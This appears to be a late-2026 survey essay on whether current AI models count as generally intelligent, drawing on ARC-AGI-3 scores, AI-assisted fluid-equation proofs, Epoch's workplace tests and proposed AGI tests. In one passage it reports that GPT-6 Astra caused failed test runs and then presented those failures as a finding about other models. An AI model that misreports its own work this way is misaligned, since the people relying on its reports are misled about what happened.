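| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 10¹⁷ | About 120 |
| Neurons with their branches in detail | 10²¹ | About 1.2 million |
| Every atom | 10⁴¹ | 10²⁶ |

If simple simulated neurons are enough for intelligence, computing power is no obstacle to simulating a human brain, but nobody knows how its neurons are connected. If intelligence depended on the movement of individual molecules, Cao argues, the simulation would be impossible in practice, because following one pair of proteins for less than a millisecond already takes massive computation. Language models avoid this problem because they don't simulate neurons in biological detail.

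Energy is another practical limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3,200 kilowatt-hours by age 18. Training a model for 100 days on 100,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt takes 240 million kilowatt-hours, about 76,000 times as much. This comparison slightly favors the brain because it leaves out the energy used during the brain's evolution. The energy used in training can also be divided among any number of copies of the model.

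The difference is much smaller once training is over. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 43 seconds. Tasks that take a model hours use far more.

Seth uses the brain's efficiency as an argument against substrate independence. An ordinary program gives the same results on any computer, but this requires constant error correction to keep its ones and zeros from changing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation, in which a program depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. Seth argues that brains are too efficient to be spending energy on error correction, so whatever they compute must be inseparable from their cells.

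Brains may well work this way, and if they do, nobody will be able to move a person's mind to a computer like a file. But a computer might still reach the same level of ability by using more energy, just as an airliner uses far more energy than a migrating goose to cross the Atlantic.

### What follows for evolution

Evolved solutions may depend on their material even when the problem does not. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips whose circuits can be rewired. According to Seth, some of the evolved circuits worked only because of where their parts were relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

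One of Thompson's circuits could distinguish a high tone from a low one. An engineer can do the same with a few lines of code that will run on almost any computer. Selection had made the circuit dependent on its chip, because selection keeps whatever works, whether or not it would work in another material. Brains may depend on their chemistry for the same reason. If so, that dependence is evidence about how brains arose, and only weak evidence that intelligence needs the same chemistry.

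If substrate independence is true, general intelligence does not require evolved tissue. Some arrangement of silicon could also produce it, but knowing this would not help anyone find that arrangement. A gigabyte of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 8 billion patterns, and nearly all of them do nothing useful when a computer runs them as programs. Natural selection took billions of years to produce an organisation that works in cells. Another process might be unable to find one, or might find one only by learning from minds that already exist.

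Suppose engineers build an intelligent machine by scanning a human brain and reproducing its connections in silicon, and every other method fails. The machine would show that intelligence does not depend on living tissue, but evolution would still be the only process that had ever produced the organisation of a generally intelligent mind.

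## How general today's machines are

Machine learning counts as a second route only if it produces generally intelligent systems. The best evidence comes from the second half of 2026, because the leading models have improved so fast that results from the spring are out of date. The most useful tests use tasks that a model cannot have practised.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based video games from ARC Prize, an organisation co-founded by Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A player sees coloured shapes on a grid and has a few controls, but nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to experiment, learn how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

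ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the organisation compares models with people. About 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, tried the games, and people were able to solve all of them. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs, so pressing buttons at random until something works earns a low score.

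In the spring of 2026, the leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. Many smaller models still cannot play the games. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, despite scoring 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test whose puzzles show the player everything at once. Exploring an unfamiliar world seems to require abilities that solving such puzzles does not.

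Astra reached 99.9% with an adapted setup that gave it a better memory. A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to stay in its input. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the record when it gets long.

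| Model | Month | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

(The November figures for the standard setup come from posts that month by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.)

Memory seems to have limited GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning did. The model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning setting at "none", but 62.7% in the standard setup with the setting at maximum. The adapted setup is also the fairer comparison with people, who kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to treat every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

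With its memory preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even when they won. In a separate test, Astra could write and run code. For one game, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

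This result counts against the claim by Roli and colleagues that an algorithm can only combine properties and uses that a programmer has specified, because nobody had told Astra what anything in the maze was for. Roli and colleagues could answer that the game's designers had fixed a small set of objects and actions in advance, whereas a real kitchen has no such list. The result also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines would fail on material kept out of their training. ARC Prize scores models on games that it has not published, although companies can still practise on the public ones.

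When ARC Prize launched the test, it said a full score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the games cover only a few skills. The games also have definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh says the games measure "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

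### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics offers a different kind of unfamiliar problem, one whose answer nobody knows. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For decades mathematicians could not tell whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed within a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. As late as June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that seemed to favour a more human approach over AI.

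De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on September 8. The solution proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained one promising approach to such problems, developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It starts with a flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The larger flow makes the ripple grow exponentially until the ripple takes over. A still finer ripple can then grow in the same way, and so on without end.

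Infinitely many stages can fit into a finite time if each is short enough. Suppose the first takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, and each doubles the fluid's top speed. After 20 stages, the top speed is about a million times what it was at the start, with about a millionth of a second left. The speed grows without limit as the time approaches one second.

The real construction is much harder, partly because the outside force has to stay smooth throughout, while earlier versions needed a rougher one. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster overcame this difficulty for several fluid equations with what Tao calls "significant AI input". Tao (2026) points out in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that they were building on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. According to Live Science, Buckmaster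 says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his work with Alpöge before it was public, but OpenAI denies having seen it. In Alpöge and Buckmaster's case, people supplied the strategy and AI helped make it work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents also started from a human idea, though they still had to turn it into a complete proof.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes two results that followed in November and relied heavily on AI. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that blowup can happen with no outside force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Alpöge and Buckmaster then proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations.

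Another result contradicted what many experts expected. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ operations by the usual method. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers thought the lowest possible value was 2. As Andreas Maier explained in November 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, then an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. With that method, doubling n multiplies the work for very large grids by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the usual method. A model that could only repeat the prevailing opinion in its training text would have favoured 2.

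The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. General intelligence requires one system to have the whole range of abilities. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, while Astra put the proof into a form that software could check. Released models also differ in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

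Mathematics also suits machines because software can check a proof. Thousands of agents can try thousands of ideas, and the software rejects those that fail. Most scientific ideas can't be checked this way. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. None of the models spontaneously suggested that an effect might not exist, which people do more freely. When models rated the ideas, they agreed only weakly with the scientists, so they were not a good substitute for an automatic check.

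A larger team does not necessarily solve this problem. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous but less novel than human work, and they still needed human guidance.

### Ordinary professional work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% meant that it could safely hand the task over. The two top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

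*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models in that round met the staff standard on any task.

The models often missed flaws in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the November round, models tended to stick with their first attempts and to favor their own output over better human work.

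*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar weakness. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website covering 35 major works, with annotations from Auden's criticism, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable could fix each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not detected any of them itself.

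An average of 82% is further from success than it sounds, because one bad mistake can spoil a piece of work. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only about one time in seven. Scores were also low on other tests that required finished work, though the models were older. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that by mid-2026 the best agents could complete fewer than 5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. In August, Claude Fable 5 led another test of office work but fully solved only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

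Epoch's finding that no model passed any task excludes a simple chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch also held the models to the standard of an experienced employee. An intelligent adult who had never worked at Epoch would probably fail many of the same tasks on the first day but, unlike the models, would keep learning.

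### Learning on the job

A model can learn a lot within one task, as Astra did in the games. But its weights don't change, so it loses what it learned when the task ends unless someone retrains it or saves notes for it to read next time. *A Definition of AGI*, which scores models on ten groups of human abilities, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an overall score of 57% in 2025 and zero for storing long-term memories.

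GPT-5 is now an old model, and notes can partly make up for the missing memory. In the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a model has only its notes to rely on, so the scores give some idea of how well this works. The best score rose quickly, from 62.7% in September to 79% in November. But the games are much shorter than a job, and employees remember a great deal that they never write down.

### Long projects

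Models can now work for a long time if success is easy to recognise. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for more than three days. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

There is less evidence of success at open-ended tasks. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had given him this plan. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, partly because some of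 the systems it needed did not exist yet, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run it.

AI research would be an especially important long project for a machine to take over. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early test results that machines cannot yet do this.

### Physical skill

Early ideas of AGI included physical tasks such as making coffee and fixing a car. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that most researchers adopted narrower definitions as robotics fell behind the rest of computing.

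Machines can be very good at one physical skill. Waymo reported in 2025 that its driverless cars, over 56.7 million miles, had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the system that drives them cannot cook a meal or mend a bicycle, and no robot is known to have anything like a person's range of physical skills. This matters only if general intelligence includes controlling a body, which Chen and colleagues deny.

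### The tests that researchers have proposed

After OpenAI and Nvidia's leaders made their announcements in September, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed over the years. It noted that none of these tests is generally accepted. The table below lists the main ones the society considered, with the evidence from recent models.

| Test | What the machine has to do | Result so far |
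| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute chats |
| Lovelace Test | Create something that its designers cannot explain | Arguably passed |
| Psychometric tests | Match people on tests of many mental abilities | Incomplete: GPT-5 scored 57% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn new games without instructions | Passed with the adapted memory, not with notes alone |
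| Employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Failed so far |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten very different tasks | No model is known to have done eight |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Untried |
| Piaget–MacGyver Room | Solve problems using whatever is in a room | Untried |
| Robot student test | Take a university degree alongside people | Untried |

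The Lovelace Test is easier to pass than its inventors intended. They wanted evidence that a machine had originated something, so a machine passes if its designers cannot explain how it produced its output. But engineers can rarely trace how a large neural network produced any particular output, even a dull one, so passing is poor evidence of originality.

The employment test, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, can be passed in part, since machines could do some jobs and not others. Models already do parts of many jobs, but Epoch's results suggest they cannot yet take over even fairly small pieces of skilled work without supervision.

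The critic Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks that range from following the plot of a new film to writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. One is to translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, much as Astra did with Navier–Stokes. Another is to master a new video game within hours. Success is harder to determine on the tasks that call for outstanding writing, because someone has to judge the quality.

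Most of the untried tests need a robot. Astra might be able to tell a robot how to make coffee, but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a test in which the machine itself has to enter a house and make the coffee.

### Which definitions today's machines meet

Legg and Hutter's definition sets no threshold for intelligence, but the leading models achieve goals in a much wider range of environments than any earlier machine.

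The models meet Chen and colleagues' standard of breadth and depth, and the case for this is stronger now than it was in February. The solution of a Millennium Prize Problem is a good candidate for the kind of discovery that Chen and colleagues require for their superhuman level.

Mollick uses a more demanding definition, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Mollick says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, and Epoch's results also suggest that it does not fully meet it.

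Today's models do not meet Hassabis's definition, which covers nearly every cognitive task, because they do not learn a job over months or judge when their own work is poor as well as people do. Their weakness in lasting learning also makes it doubtful that they match a well-educated adult across all the abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. ARC Prize requires a system to acquire every skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and no model has shown that it can do this. Models are even further from the original idea of AGI, which includes physical work.

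The working definition requires learning and problem-solving "as humans do". The best models of late 2026 meet it for problems they can work on through text, images and software in a single session. They learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed, and they can write software, annotate poetry and prove new theorems. They do not yet meet it if "as humans do" includes learning that builds up over years.
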